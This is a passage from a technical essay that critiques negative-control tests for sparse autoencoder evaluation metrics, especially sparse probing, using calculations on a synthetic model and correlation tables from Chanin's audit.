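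A complete report of a control would therefore include the level, the correlation and the spread of control scores across SAEs. The scatter plots in Chanin's appendix show individual scores, but he relies mostly on correlation to argue which metrics pass.

### Why a sound metric can correlate with quality

In practice, an SAE's quality is connected in several ways to its information about untracked features, so a control score need not be zero.

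A control score can rise with SAE quality even when no SAE in the panel has a latent for the untracked feature. A better SAE may have a cleaner latent for that feature's parent, which gives a probe for the untracked feature a better signal. The rise then reflects a real improvement in the parent's latent.

Improving an SAE can also lower its control score. In the earlier three-feature example, one latent fired for both the tracked feature B and the untracked feature C, so a probe could use it to detect C. In a better SAE, the latent fires only for B, and the information about C is lost. The control score therefore falls, as it should if the metric accurately measures the information in the latents.

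A negative correlation can also mean that the metric gives worse SAEs higher scores in general. Scores on tracked features help to distinguish these cases. If tracked-feature scores rise with SAE quality while control scores fall, the loss of mixed latents is a plausible explanation. If both fall, the metric is probably flawed.

The last connection is through L0, which the audit deliberately varies across its panel. As L0 rises, GT-F1 falls in four of the five designs, while GT-MCC stays level or rises gently. If a metric's control score rises with L0, because more active latents give the probe more to choose from, it will tend to correlate positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1, even if neither kind of quality affects it. The audit's correlations for single untracked features have these signs.

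This is the same kind of confounding as in the vaccine studies, where health influenced both vaccination and death. A simple remedy is to rank the five designs separately at each L0 target and average the seven correlations. Differences in L0 between SAEs would then have little effect on the result.

### Conditions for a reliable control

These objections and precedents suggest six conditions, which Chanin doesn't set out as a list:

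- The control task uses the same procedure as the ordinary task, including the same probe, the same number of latents and the same balance of positive and negative examples.
- The SAE really has no latent for the control feature.
- SAE quality has no indirect route to the control score, such as a tracked parent's latent or a difference in L0.
- The researcher knows the floor.
- The control feature fires often enough to provide a useful number of positive examples.
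- The panel has enough SAEs to distinguish a correlation from chance.

The balance of positive and negative examples matters because it sets the score for guessing. If only 10% of the examples are positive, a probe that always predicts "negative" is right 90% of the time. A control with that balance would look alarming beside an ordinary task where guessing is right 50% of the time.

Even with balanced examples, 50% can be the wrong floor. In the synthetic hierarchy, a third-level feature fires on fewer than 1% of samples, and always fires when one of its children does. If the researcher draws the negative examples at random, a perfect latent for the parent detects an untracked child with more than 99% accuracy. Against a floor of 50%, any metric that registers this information would look faulty, however good the SAE.

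The oracle SAE offers a better floor, because its control score shows how much a correct set of latents gives away. A researcher could then compute

excess = control score of the trained SAE − control score of the oracle

for each SAE. This use of the oracle is a proposal derived from the argument above, and Chanin does not make it. But he includes the oracle in his full-panel correlations for control tasks, so he must already have its scores.

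A positive excess means the trained SAE scores higher on the metric because of information that a perfect SAE would not have. One source is interference from overlapping directions, which affects a trained encoder but not the oracle. The excess can also be negative, because a trained SAE may have a poor latent for the parent. The oracle's score is therefore a reference point and not a strict minimum.

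One control feature isn't enough to set the floor, because parents and other correlated features provide more information about some features than others. Bots and colleagues describe a method from drug safety research that uses many negative controls, 37 in one case and 67 in another, to estimate the usual spread of errors. The oracle's scores on many untracked features could provide the same estimate for an SAE metric. Features inside and outside the trees should have separate averages. Bots and colleagues warn that controls with opposite biases can show no bias overall when combined.

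Rare features make a control score harder to interpret because they provide few test examples. Each set of tasks in the audit draws on 60,000 activations, and at the firing rates calculated earlier, an untracked feature fires in only about 24 to 72 of them. The full quota for a sparse-probing task is 512 positive examples for training and 1,500 for testing, which requires a feature that fires on 3.4% of activations. Suppose a control has 30 positive examples and the researcher tests on a fifth of them and an equal number of negatives. The test set then has only 12 examples, and the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Averaging 20 such tasks would reduce the standard error to about 3 points.

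Some of that noise affects every SAE equally, because they are all scored on the same examples. The rest randomly changes the ranking of the SAEs and pulls ρ toward zero. A metric can therefore pass the correlation test because the control is too weak to detect a problem. When Chanin reran sparse probing with more frequent features, the control correlation rose. The extra positive examples would have made the scores less noisy, which may explain part of the rise.

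A control feature that fires more often gives more positive examples, but the autoencoder may also be more likely to learn a latent for it, which would make it unsuitable as a control. Drawing a larger pool of activations is safer, and it is easy with synthetic data.

Even a noiseless score can correlate with quality by chance. The table gives approximate cut-offs for ρ in a two-sided test at the 5% level and the standard deviation of ρ when the two rankings are unrelated.

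| SAEs in the panel | Cut-off, ignoring sign | Standard deviation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The first row applies to the audit's main panel. To see whether the results depended on the details of the synthetic model, Chanin also trained five SAEs on each of three variants. With five SAEs, only a perfect ordering passes the test, because a ρ of 0.9 or stronger, in either direction, occurs by chance about 8% of the time.

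Adding the oracle and the three degraded SAEs brings each of these small panels to nine, but a metric can then get a high ρ across all nine by separating broken SAEs from working ones, without ranking the working ones correctly.

The cut-off of 0.33 for the main panel is too lenient as well, because it assumes 35 independent SAEs, and SAEs of the same design tend to resemble one another. If design determined both quality and control score, the panel would behave more like five SAEs than 35, and a ρ of 0.5 would be unremarkable. Even with correct cut-offs, about one of the 18 control correlations in the audit's main table would pass a 5% test by chance if every true correlation were zero.

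A correlation below the cut-off doesn't show that the true value is zero. With 35 independent SAEs, an observed ρ of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.5. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result. For an SAE metric, that means choosing the largest control correlation that would be harmless, then checking whether the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were 0.3 in either direction, a ρ of 0.2 from these 35 SAEs would be inconclusive.

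## How an autoencoder carries information about features it does not track

An SAE with no latent for a feature can still give a probe a lot of information about it. In the synthetic model, this information can come from a tracked parent feature, other features that fire at the same time, overlapping directions, or latents that blend several features. Under Chanin's rule, a high control score counts as evidence against the metric, but most of these routes would raise the score of even a sound metric. Most of the sizes below are calculated from the synthetic model's published settings, and nobody has checked them against trained SAEs.

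### A tracked parent

An untracked feature in one of the trees never fires without its parent, and the parent is tracked. Suppose a researcher builds a task with equal numbers of positives, where the child fires, and negatives, where it doesn't. A probe with access to the parent's latent can predict "child" whenever that latent fires. It gets every positive right, and it gets a negative wrong only if the parent happens to be firing there. If the parent fires in a share q of the negatives, the accuracy is

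½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − q) = 1 − q/2

With q = 0.05 the probe scores 97.5%, and with q = 0.4 it scores 80%.

The size of q depends on how the researcher picks the negatives. If they are random samples, q is close to the parent's firing rate, which is tiny. Chanin gives feature 8,000 as an example of an untracked one. By the same calculation as the earlier firing rates, it fires on about 0.06% of samples, and all three of its ancestors are tracked.

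| Latent the probe uses | Firing rate | Accuracy with random negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.26% | 99.9% |
| Grandparent | 1.0% | 99.5% |
| Top of the tree | 4.1% | 98.0% |

So if an SAE has learned none of this tree's features except the top one, a one-latent probe on it still detects feature 8,000 with 98% accuracy.

These figures assume that each latent fires exactly when its feature does, which is true of the oracle. The oracle would therefore score almost 100% on any untracked feature in a tree and roughly 50% on those outside the trees. About 55% of the untracked features are in trees, so the oracle would average about 78% on control features chosen at random. A score of 75% from a trained SAE on the same tasks would not be suspicious.

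A trained SAE usually has an imperfect latent for the parent. If that latent fires on a share r of the positives, the accuracy becomes (r + 1 − q)/2. If q is negligible, raising r from 0.8 to 1 increases the control score from 90% to 100%. More accurate parent latents could therefore account for a large rise in control scores across a panel of SAEs.

The remedy is to take the negatives from samples in which the parent fires and the child doesn't. Then q is 1, and a probe on the parent's latent does no better than chance. There are enough such samples. In a pool of 60,000 activations, the parent of feature 8,000 fires about 155 times, 118 of them without the child. The audit's TPP control already has this property, because it compares four siblings with one another and their shared parent fires in every sample. The sparse-probing control has it only if its negatives were chosen this way. A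 researcher could also restrict the control to the 5,504 features outside the trees.

### Features that fire together

A parent is an extreme case of a correlated feature, and most correlations are weaker. In text, a feature for stethoscopes would often fire near a feature for hospitals, though either can fire alone. If only the hospital feature has a latent, that latent's activation is weak evidence that the stethoscope feature is active too.

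In the synthetic model the looser correlations come from the 25 random numbers that all the features' draws share. Take a tracked feature t and an untracked feature u whose draws have a correlation of ρ. For small ρ, the chance that t fires when u does is approximately

P(t | u) ≈ p_t + ρ × φ(τ_t) × φ(τ_u) / p_u

Here p_t and p_u are the firing probabilities, τ_t and τ_u are the thresholds the draws must exceed, and φ is the height of the bell curve at a threshold. A typical ρ is 0.05. If u fires on 0.1% of samples and t is the most frequent feature, the chance that t fires rises from 40% to about 47% when u is active. A probe on t's latent alone would detect u with about 53% accuracy. For a tracked feature that fires on 5% of samples, the chance rises from 5% to about 7%, and the accuracy is 51%.

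One latent of this kind is nearly useless for detecting u, but a probe can add up many of them. The gain is limited because the shared numbers account for about a quarter of the variance of each draw, and the rest is independent noise. Even a probe given the exact values of all 25 shared numbers would detect u with only about 80% accuracy, and a probe with 16 latents has far less information than that.

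Chanin thinks that a probe can use correlated tracked latents once the untracked features fire often enough. The most likely reason is sample size, since a probe has to find a correlation in the training data before it can use it. Distinguishing a 7% firing rate from a 5% one with any confidence takes over a thousand positives, and a feature like number 8,000 has about 37 in the whole pool. With so few, the probe can't tell the useful latents from thousands of useless ones that happen to fire a little more often in the positives. Raising the firing rates gives the probe more positives to learn from. It also puts more active features in each sample, which gives the probe more evidence about the shared numbers.

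Sample size can't be the whole explanation, though. One of Chanin's variants raises the firing rates by half, which would turn 37 positives into about 55. That is still far too few to detect correlations of 0.05, but a parent stands out after a handful of positives. If correlated latents explain his result, they are more likely to be parents than features connected only through the shared numbers.

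The oracle also helps to measure this route. Its latents contain no errors, so anything it scores above 50% on a feature outside the trees must come from co-firing (or from noise in a small test set). A researcher can also switch the correlations off. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SynthSAEBench, they varied the strength of the correlations from zero to two and a half times the standard setting. Stronger correlations slightly lowered the F1 of the SAEs' latents, but had less effect than superposition, and they suspect that superposition and the hierarchy mask the effect of the correlations. Co-firing could matter much more in a language model, where strongly related concepts are common.

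### Overlapping directions

The features outside the trees also share the 768 dimensions with all the other features. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√768, or 0.036, so every active feature slightly changes the reading along every other direction.

A rough estimate shows how much a single latent could reveal this way. Suppose that its encoder simply reads the activation along one tracked feature's direction. About 34 features are active, each with a strength of around 4.5, and their small contributions are as likely to be negative as positive. They add up to background noise of

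√34 × 4.5 × 0.036 ≈ 0.95

An untracked feature with a cosine similarity of 0.15 to that direction, which is about the average for a nearest neighbour, shifts the reading by 4.5 × 0.15, or about 0.68. The shift is smaller than the noise. With the best cut-off, a probe would detect the feature with an accuracy of

Φ(0.68 / (2 × 0.95)) ≈ 64%

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. If the probe could combine readings along the 16 nearest tracked directions, its accuracy would be about 86%.

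But a probe on an SAE receives these readings only after the encoder has set everything below the firing threshold to zero, which destroys most of the signal. A latent's own feature produces a reading of about 4.5. If the threshold were half that, 2.25, noise alone would cross it in 0.9% of cases. Over 4,096 latents, that is about 36 false firings per sample, more than the L0 of most SAEs in the audit. A threshold of 3 cuts the false firings to about three per sample, so trained thresholds are probably closer to 3.

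At a threshold of 3, the untracked feature raises the latent's false firing rate from 0.08% to 0.7%. The latent still fires so rarely that the probe's accuracy falls to 50.3%. With the 16 best-placed latents, accuracy would be about 52%. Overlap should therefore contribute almost nothing to a control score for an SAE with an ordinary encoder. This estimate is crude because a trained encoder can learn to cancel some of the interference, and thresholds differ between latents.

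Adding dimensions weakens this route further. With twice as many dimensions, the noise and the shift would both shrink by a factor of √2, so a linear reading would still reach 64%. But the latent's own feature would still produce a reading of 4.5, so the same threshold would exclude more of the interference. A control score that fell as the dimensions increased would suggest overlap as the source.

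Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, may be an exception because they have no fixed threshold. The version in the audit's testbed always makes its full number of selections. On average, only 25 of the 34 active features are among the first 4,096 features. After finding all of those, an SAE that makes 45 selections has about 20 left, and the remaining activation is mostly untracked features. It then selects whichever directions happen to overlap with those untracked features.

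Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found evidence of this. They trained SAEs with an L0 of 25 on versions of the synthetic model with between 256 and 1,536 dimensions. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features, which made reconstruction worse for the other designs. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed a larger share of the variance as overlap increased, but their GT-MCC and F1 fell, meaning their latents matched the real features less well. It's a reasonable guess that these latents also carry more information about untracked features, but they didn't test this. A control on features outside the trees, reported separately for each design, would test it.

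A latent that fires because of interference fires when its own feature is absent, which lowers its precision and therefore its GT-F1. So leakage through overlap is an error in the SAE, unlike leakage through a parent.

### Feature hedging

Overlap is a property of the feature directions, so it would exist even if the SAE had learned them all perfectly. A latent can also take on part of an untracked feature during training. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that this happens when an SAE is too narrow to give each correlated feature its own latent.

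Their simplest example has two features at right angles, a parent and a child, and an SAE with one latent. The parent fires on 25% of samples, and the child on a fifth of those. The ideal latent would represent the parent and ignore the child. After training, the latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder.

A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Let the parent fire alone with probability a and together with the child with probability b, each with strength 1. Let the latent point at an angle θ from the parent towards the child, with the same direction for its encoder and decoder. The squared reconstruction error is smallest when

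tan 2θ = 2b/a

In the example, a is 0.20 and b is 0.05, so θ is about 13 degrees. The latent has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the parent and 0.23 with the child. A latent that pointed exactly at the parent would have an average error of 0.050, because it would miss the child completely whenever the child fired. The tilted latent has some error every time it fires, but its average error is lower, at 0.038, so training favors it.

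This latent fires more strongly when the parent and child are both present (1.20) than when the parent is present alone (0.97). In this noise-free example, a one-latent probe with a cut-off between those values would detect the child with 100% accuracy, even if the researcher followed the advice above and used only negatives in which the parent is present.

Chanin and colleagues tried other relationships between the two features:

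- If the features fire independently, the latent learns the first one cleanly. The decoder's constant offset picks up some of the second, but a constant can't tell a probe anything about a particular sample.
- With a looser positive correlation, the latent hedges when the sparsity penalty is weak and learns the correct direction when it is strong.
- Where the second feature tends to fire when the first doesn't, the latent acquires a negative component of it. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because the negative component never makes the latent fire more often.

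In the looser positive and negative cases, an SAE retrained with two latents learned both features perfectly. Hedging comes from a shortage of latents combined with the pressure to reconstruct. This distinguishes it from feature absorption, which comes from the pressure to be sparse and gets worse as an SAE gets wider.

Hedging could be common in the audit's trees and still barely affect a control score. Each third-level parent has four mutually exclusive children, and by the earlier calculation one of them is active about 95% of the time when the parent is active. If the children are equally frequent, the same method gives a parent latent with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the parent and about 0.22 to each child. Any active child then strengthens the latent by the same amount, so a probe can use it to detect that some child is active but not to distinguish between siblings. Hedging helps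 a probe only where one of the features mixed into a latent is more prominent than the others, or where the untracked feature has no such siblings.

Real text isn't so symmetrical. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma-2-2b, added one more, and continued training. For comparison, they also trained the original SAE on the same extra data without the new latent. The new latent responded to HTML links to CSS files, which set the appearance of a web page. The old latent that had lost the largest component in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking such files. So before the addition, the "rel" latent seems to have held part of a CSS feature for which the SAE had no latent.

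Hedging degree is a measure based on the same procedure. It adds 64 latents and finds how much the old decoder directions change along the new ones, minus how much they change along random directions. Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, the narrow ones hedged far more, especially those with 4,096 or fewer, but even the widest scored above zero. Matryoshka SAEs are particularly prone to hedging because each of their inner subsets has to act as a very narrow SAE. They had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 in the synthetic tests, so a good average on those scores doesn't rule out hedging.

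With known features there is a cheaper check. Suppose that latent j corresponds to tracked feature t, and the researcher wants to know how much of untracked feature u it contains:

mixing = wⱼ · d_u − d_t · d_u

The second term subtracts the overlap that the two true directions already have. Later work on L0 uses a similar subtraction to separate mixing from superposition in a small model.

Choosing different negatives can remove a parent feature from the control, but it can't remove hedging. Giving the SAE a latent for every feature should remove most of the hedging, but it would leave no untracked features to test.

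### The wrong L0

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a small model with five features, two of which were active on average. One feature tended to fire with each of the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. They then started another SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the feature that tended to fire with them.

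Latents again mix features because doing so lowers reconstruction error. In a larger model with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. When the encoder can activate only five latents for 11 active features, each latent can reduce the error by including parts of other features that usually occur with its own. Setting L0 too high also led to mixing, but many latents stayed correct, whereas with an L0 of 5 every latent was affected.

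The experiment most relevant to the audit combines both problems. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature model. The best L0 was close to 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the less frequent features.

By the same reasoning, the right L0 for the audit's SAEs is about 25, since 25 of the active features are among the first 4,096. The panel's targets run from 15 to 45, so 10 of the 35 SAEs are below the right value and 20 are above it. Mixing probably varies across the panel for this reason, so L0 can affect control scores through mixing as well as through the number of latents available to the probe. Comparing SAEs only with others at the same L0 target, as suggested earlier, would account for both effects.

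Researchers can also measure signs of mixing without knowing the true features. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their decoder directions will resemble one another, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine similarity between these directions over all pairs of latents. In the small models, this average was lowest at the correct L0, including in the narrow SAEs. For one layer of Gemma-2-2b, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it could be used to rule out an L0 that was much too low but not to identify the best one. The average also doesn't show which features a latent has mixed in.

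Sparse probing worked best at an L0 of around 200 for SAEs with 32,768 latents, both on that layer and on a layer of Llama-3.2-1b, a small model from Meta. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that public SAEs very commonly have an L0 below 100. If their account is right, many of the SAEs that researchers use on language models mix features because their L0 is too low, as well as because they have too few latents.

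### What a high control score counts against

A parent or co-firing feature also gives the oracle a high score, so a high score from either is a reason to choose a different control. Overlap and mixing are errors in the trained SAE and don't affect the oracle, so a metric that detects them may be working correctly. Its score is still misleading as a measure of quality, because an SAE that mixes in more untracked features could rank higher.

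| Source of the score | Largest effect, by calculation | How to isolate it | What a high score counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked parent | Up to 99.9% accuracy | Use negatives in which the parent fires | The choice of control feature or negatives |
| Co-firing | About 53% from one latent, with a ceiling near 80% | Score the oracle on features outside the trees, or switch correlations off | The choice of control feature |
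| Overlapping directions | 64% from one reading, but about 50% after the threshold | Subtract the oracle's score, then add dimensions | The SAE, whose latents fire on interference |
| Hedging or a wrong L0 | 100% in a noise-free example | Measure how much of the feature the latents' directions contain | The SAE, and the metric if it ranks mixed SAEs higher |
| None of these | Unknown | Use a feature outside the trees, with correlations off and no mixing | The metric |

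## The control applied to sparse probing

Sparse probing is easy to turn into a control, because the researcher can run the same task on any feature. The task is to decide from a few latents whether the feature is firing. The original version by Karvonen and colleagues uses labelled text and works as follows:

1. Collect activations from text where the concept is present (positives) and from text where it is absent (negatives).
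2. Run them through the SAE's encoder to get the latents.
3. For each latent, compare its average activation on the positives with its average on the negatives.
4. Keep the k latents with the largest differences and fit a logistic regression to them. This is a weighted sum of the k latents plus a constant, converted to a probability, and the probe predicts "positive" if the probability is above one half.
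5. Report the probe's accuracy on examples held back from training.

Karvonen and colleagues use k = 1, 2 and 5 and focus on k = 1, because a concept that maps to a single latent is easiest to interpret. Chanin treats k = 16 as the standard setting on synthetic data and also reports k = 1 and k = 4.

### The 92 tasks

For the synthetic version, Chanin generated 92 tasks, each testing whether a feature or a combination of features is firing. He included combinations because a human concept may not correspond to a single feature. In his example, a model might represent the concept "is the letter L" as "is a capital L or is a lowercase l". Each Boolean task combines two or three features with "and" or "or", and the features can be all tracked, all untracked or a mixture.

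All the tasks draw on one pool of 60,000 activations, and each task has equal numbers of positives and negatives. Chanin repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Each seed produces a new pool and a new choice of features, but the SAEs stay the same.

The table lists his examples and the number of positives each should have in the pool. These numbers come from the earlier calculation of firing rates.

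| Type of task | Features that must fire | Calculated positives |
|---|---|---|
| Single tracked | 1,347 | 210 |
| Boolean tracked | 17 and 1,098 | 25 |
| Boolean tracked | (12 and 123) or 1,037 | 500 |
| Single untracked | 12,492 | 57 |
| Boolean untracked | 12,340 or 15,873 | 90 |
| Boolean mixed | 2,143 and 15,873 | 0.1 |

None of these comes near the full quota of about 2,000 positives. The last is practically impossible, because its two features fire together only about once in 750,000 samples. Chanin may have meant it only as an illustration, but any "and" with a feature this rare has the same problem. The usable mixed tasks must therefore be mostly "or" combinations, where tracked features supply most of the positives. If the example used "or", feature 2,143 would account for about 80% of its positives, and a more frequent tracked feature in its place would account for nearly all.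 So the mixed tasks are much closer to ordinary tasks than to controls.

### Which untracked features did the control use?

An untracked feature inside a tree is a poor control, because the latent for its tracked parent can identify it almost perfectly. Chanin doesn't say whether the single untracked tasks include such features. The three untracked features in his probing examples (12,340, 12,492 and 15,873) are outside the trees. Three untracked features chosen at random would all be outside the trees only 9% of the time, so the examples are weak evidence that he excluded features inside trees. The published code should show whether he did.

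The control scores themselves would also help, since the oracle should average about 50% on features outside the trees and about 78% on a random mixture. Chanin shows the control accuracies in scatter plots but gives no numbers for them, and he argues only from their correlations with quality.

If he did use only features outside the trees, the control was too weak to detect much leakage. If four fifths of the 57 positives for feature 12,492 go into training with an equal number of negatives, each class has 46 examples. The most frequent feature fires on 40% of samples with a strength of about 5. With so few examples, its latent's average will typically differ by about 0.5 between the two classes by chance. A latent with a real but weak connection to the target, which fires on 7% of positives and 5% of negatives, has a true difference of only 0.1. Ranking latents by the difference in their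 averages will therefore tend to select frequent latents unrelated to the target.

### Results on the standard synthetic model

Chanin reports these correlations (Spearman's ρ) between probe accuracy and the two measures of SAE quality. He expects accuracy on tracked and mixed tasks to correlate with at least one measure, and accuracy on untracked tasks to correlate with neither.

| Task | k = 1, GT-MCC | k = 1, GT-F1 | k = 4, GT-MCC | k = 4, GT-F1 | k = 16, GT-MCC | k = 16, GT-F1 |
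|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tracked | +0.70 | +0.31 | +0.76 | +0.46 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Boolean tracked | +0.48 | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.37 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Boolean mixed | +0.55 | +0.52 | +0.65 | +0.45 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| Single untracked | +0.01 | −0.35 | +0.23 | −0.58 | +0.19 | −0.37 |
| Boolean untracked | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.41 | −0.53 | −0.22 | −0.53 |

The k = 16 figures come from the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin's appendix plots use only 15 of them for other values of k, and the k = 1 and k = 4 figures here may also come from only 15.

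Sparse probing accuracy on single tracked features at k = 1 has a correlation of +0.70 with quality as measured by GT-MCC. The same procedure on untracked features gives +0.01. The correlation for untracked features is somewhat higher at k = 4 and k = 16, but still well below the correlation for tracked features. Chanin concludes that sparse probing is reasonably well calibrated to GT-MCC.

Sparse probing follows GT-MCC more closely than it follows GT-F1, which is odd because GT-MCC depends only on the decoder and sparse probing never uses it. Chanin's explanation is that the probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often doesn't lower the score.

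The balanced classes are probably another reason. Feature 1,347 fires on about 0.36% of samples. Suppose two SAEs each have an imperfect latent for it, and a one-latent probe predicts "positive" whenever its latent fires.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 95% | 50% | 0.66 | 97.3% |
| Latent B | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 90.0% |

Half of latent A's firings are false positives, but they occur on only 0.34% of the negatives, so they lower its probe score by less than 0.2 percentage points. Latent B has no false positives, but it misses a fifth of the positives, which lowers its score by 10 points. Latent A therefore gets the higher probe score despite its lower F1.

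This matters across the panel because SAEs with a higher L0 have better recall and worse precision, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found. Probe accuracy should therefore tend to rise with L0 while GT-F1 falls, which could produce the correlation of −0.22 for single tracked features at k = 16.

### Near-perfect scores on tracked features

At k = 16, almost every trained SAE detects single tracked features with more than 99% accuracy, although GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. The correlation of +0.49 therefore comes from differences of less than one percentage point. Chanin calls this saturation and notes that it makes good SAEs hard to distinguish with this metric.

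A probe with 16 latents can reach such scores by combining latents for narrower features. Suppose an SAE has no latent for a feature at the second level of a tree but has clean latents for its four children. By the earlier calculation, one of the four almost always fires when the parent does. A probe on one child's latent detects a quarter of the positives and scores 62.5%, while a probe on all four detects nearly all of them and scores close to 100%. The four latents do contain the information, but it would be wrong to conclude from the score that the SAE has a latent for the parent. An SAE with a proper latent for the parent would score 37.5 points higher at k = 1, but this difference disappears at k = 16.

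The correlations fit this account. On single tracked features, the correlation with GT-MCC falls from +0.76 at k = 4 to +0.49 at k = 16, where accuracy has almost no room to vary. On Boolean tracked tasks, the correlation rises with k, up to +0.87. A concept made of two or three features usually needs more than one latent, so these tasks are harder and probably leave more room for accuracy to differ between SAEs.

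The ceiling arises partly because the synthetic features are unusually easy to detect. Linear probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the raw activations had an average AUC of 0.9999. (AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) Scores on language models are lower. One Gemma-2-2b SAE that Chanin tested averaged 72% at k = 1 and 85% at k = 5. But Karvonen and colleagues still found that sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range across SAE designs, widths and levels of sparsity. All their SAEs did beat a baseline of 65%, which came from a probe on k raw entries of the activation vector.

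### Does a negative correlation count as a pass?

All six control correlations with GT-F1 are negative. The two at k = 16 are −0.37 and −0.53, both larger in magnitude than even the lenient cut-off of 0.33. Chanin doesn't discuss these figures. On ordinary tasks a metric needs to track only one of the two measures of quality, but a control should correlate with neither.

Sparse probing arguably still passes the control. The control is mainly meant to detect whether better SAEs get higher scores for features they don't track, which would make the metric look more accurate than it is. Here, better SAEs tend to get lower scores for those features, which could happen even with a sound metric because better SAEs have fewer mixed latents.

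But a negative correlation can still damage a ranking. On a language model, a researcher doesn't know which concepts an SAE tracks, so a benchmark will probably contain some that it doesn't. Here is an invented example in which 20% of the tasks are of that kind:

| | Tracked tasks | Untracked tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse SAE | 99.2% | 60% | 91.4% |
| Better SAE | 99.6% | 55% | 90.7% |

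A better SAE can outscore a worse one on the tracked tasks but rank below it overall. Saturation makes this more likely, because when tracked scores differ by less than a point, a few untracked tasks can determine the ranking. Whether this happens in practice depends on how widely the control scores vary, which a correlation doesn't measure.

The negative correlations are a hint that the control used features inside the trees, which conflicts with the hint from Chanin's examples. The single untracked row has the signs that, as explained earlier, a control score would have if it rose with L0. Control accuracy would rise with L0 if the tasks included features inside the trees, because it would then depend mainly on the recall of the parent's latent.

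The correlations with GT-MCC are also negative in the Boolean untracked row, but L0 doesn't explain them. They would make sense if the weaker designs leaked more. Matching Pursuit is a likely example, since its latents can fire on interference from untracked features, but this is a guess. Ranking the SAEs within each L0 target, as suggested earlier, and then within each design would test both explanations.

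Sparse probing passes the control against GT-MCC, at least at k = 1, but fails it against GT-F1 by Chanin's own standard. The control was mainly designed to catch a different kind of failure.

### Changing the synthetic model

Chanin repeated the control on three variants of the synthetic model. One halves every feature's firing probability, another multiplies it by 1.5, and the third leaves the probabilities alone but multiplies the spread of firing strengths by 2.5. Each variant has the small panel of nine SAEs described earlier, five of them trained, and a single task seed. These are the correlations with GT-MCC at k = 16 for single features:

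| Synthetic model | SAEs | Tracked, all SAEs | Tracked, trained SAEs only | Untracked, all SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rates halved | 9 | +0.68 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| Standard | 39 | +0.58 | +0.49 | +0.23 |
| Firing rates × 1.5 | 9 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.73 |
| Spread of strengths × 2.5 | 9 | +0.98 | +0.90 | +0.67 |

On the last two variants, the control correlation is higher than the standard model's correlation for tracked features. Chanin concludes that the good result on the standard model depends on how often its features fire. His explanation, mentioned earlier, is that a probe can detect frequent features through correlated tracked latents. He doesn't see this as a reason to drop sparse probing, but he warns that its apparent insensitivity to untracked features isn't guaranteed elsewhere. The warning is fair because nobody knows how often a language model's untracked features fire.

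The evidence for the trend is weak. With nine SAEs, only the correlation of +0.73 exceeds the 5% cut-off, and only just. The oracle and the degraded SAEs can also inflate the correlation. If the two SAEs with random weights come last on both quality and control score, the oracle comes first on both, and the other six are in random order, the expected ρ is 0.70, about what Chanin found on the last two variants. The high correlations may therefore show only that working SAEs score higher than broken ones on the control, not that the better SAEs score higher among those that were trained. Chanin analyses the trained SAEs separately for tracked features but not for untracked ones, so his published correlations can't distinguish these possibilities.

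The low control correlation for the halved rates isn't reassuring either, because sparse probing didn't rank the trained SAEs correctly on that variant even on tracked features, where the correlation was 0.00. Chanin attributes that result to how GT-MCC rises and falls with L0 on the variant, not to a fault in the metric.

The variant with more variable strengths doesn't fit the explanation based on firing rates. Chanin describes both it and the 1.5× variant as having higher firing rates, but by his own description only the strengths change in this variant. If anything, its features should fire slightly less often, because the program sets negative strengths to zero and a wider spread makes them more common. By calculation, this cancels at most a few percent of firings.

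Differences in recall may be a better explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a wider spread of firing strengths raised MCC and lowered F1 for every design, since weak firings are hard to distinguish from interference. If SAEs differ in how many weak firings they catch, their accuracy on tracked features will vary more, which fits the rise in the tracked correlation to +0.98. The same differences would carry over to untracked features inside the trees through their parents' latents. If so, the control correlation should fall back toward zero for features outside the trees.

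A researcher could also test Chanin's explanation by deleting latents, without changing the synthetic model. Most trees have 21 tracked features, and the one at the top fires on between 3% and 8% of samples. Deleting the oracle's latents for all 21 would guarantee that the top feature is untracked, and it would still fire often enough to supply roughly the full quota of positives. The oracle's score on that feature would measure how much a probe can learn from correlated latents when it has plenty of examples. Deleting the matching latents from the trained SAEs would show whether the better SAEs score higher on the same control.

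## The control applied to probe perturbation and spurious-correlation removal

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) set some latents to zero and measure how a classifier's accuracy changes, whereas sparse probing only reads the latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024) introduced both metrics, and SAEBench later included them. Chanin ran the negative control on TPP, with confusing results, but couldn't build one for SCR.

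### How TPP works

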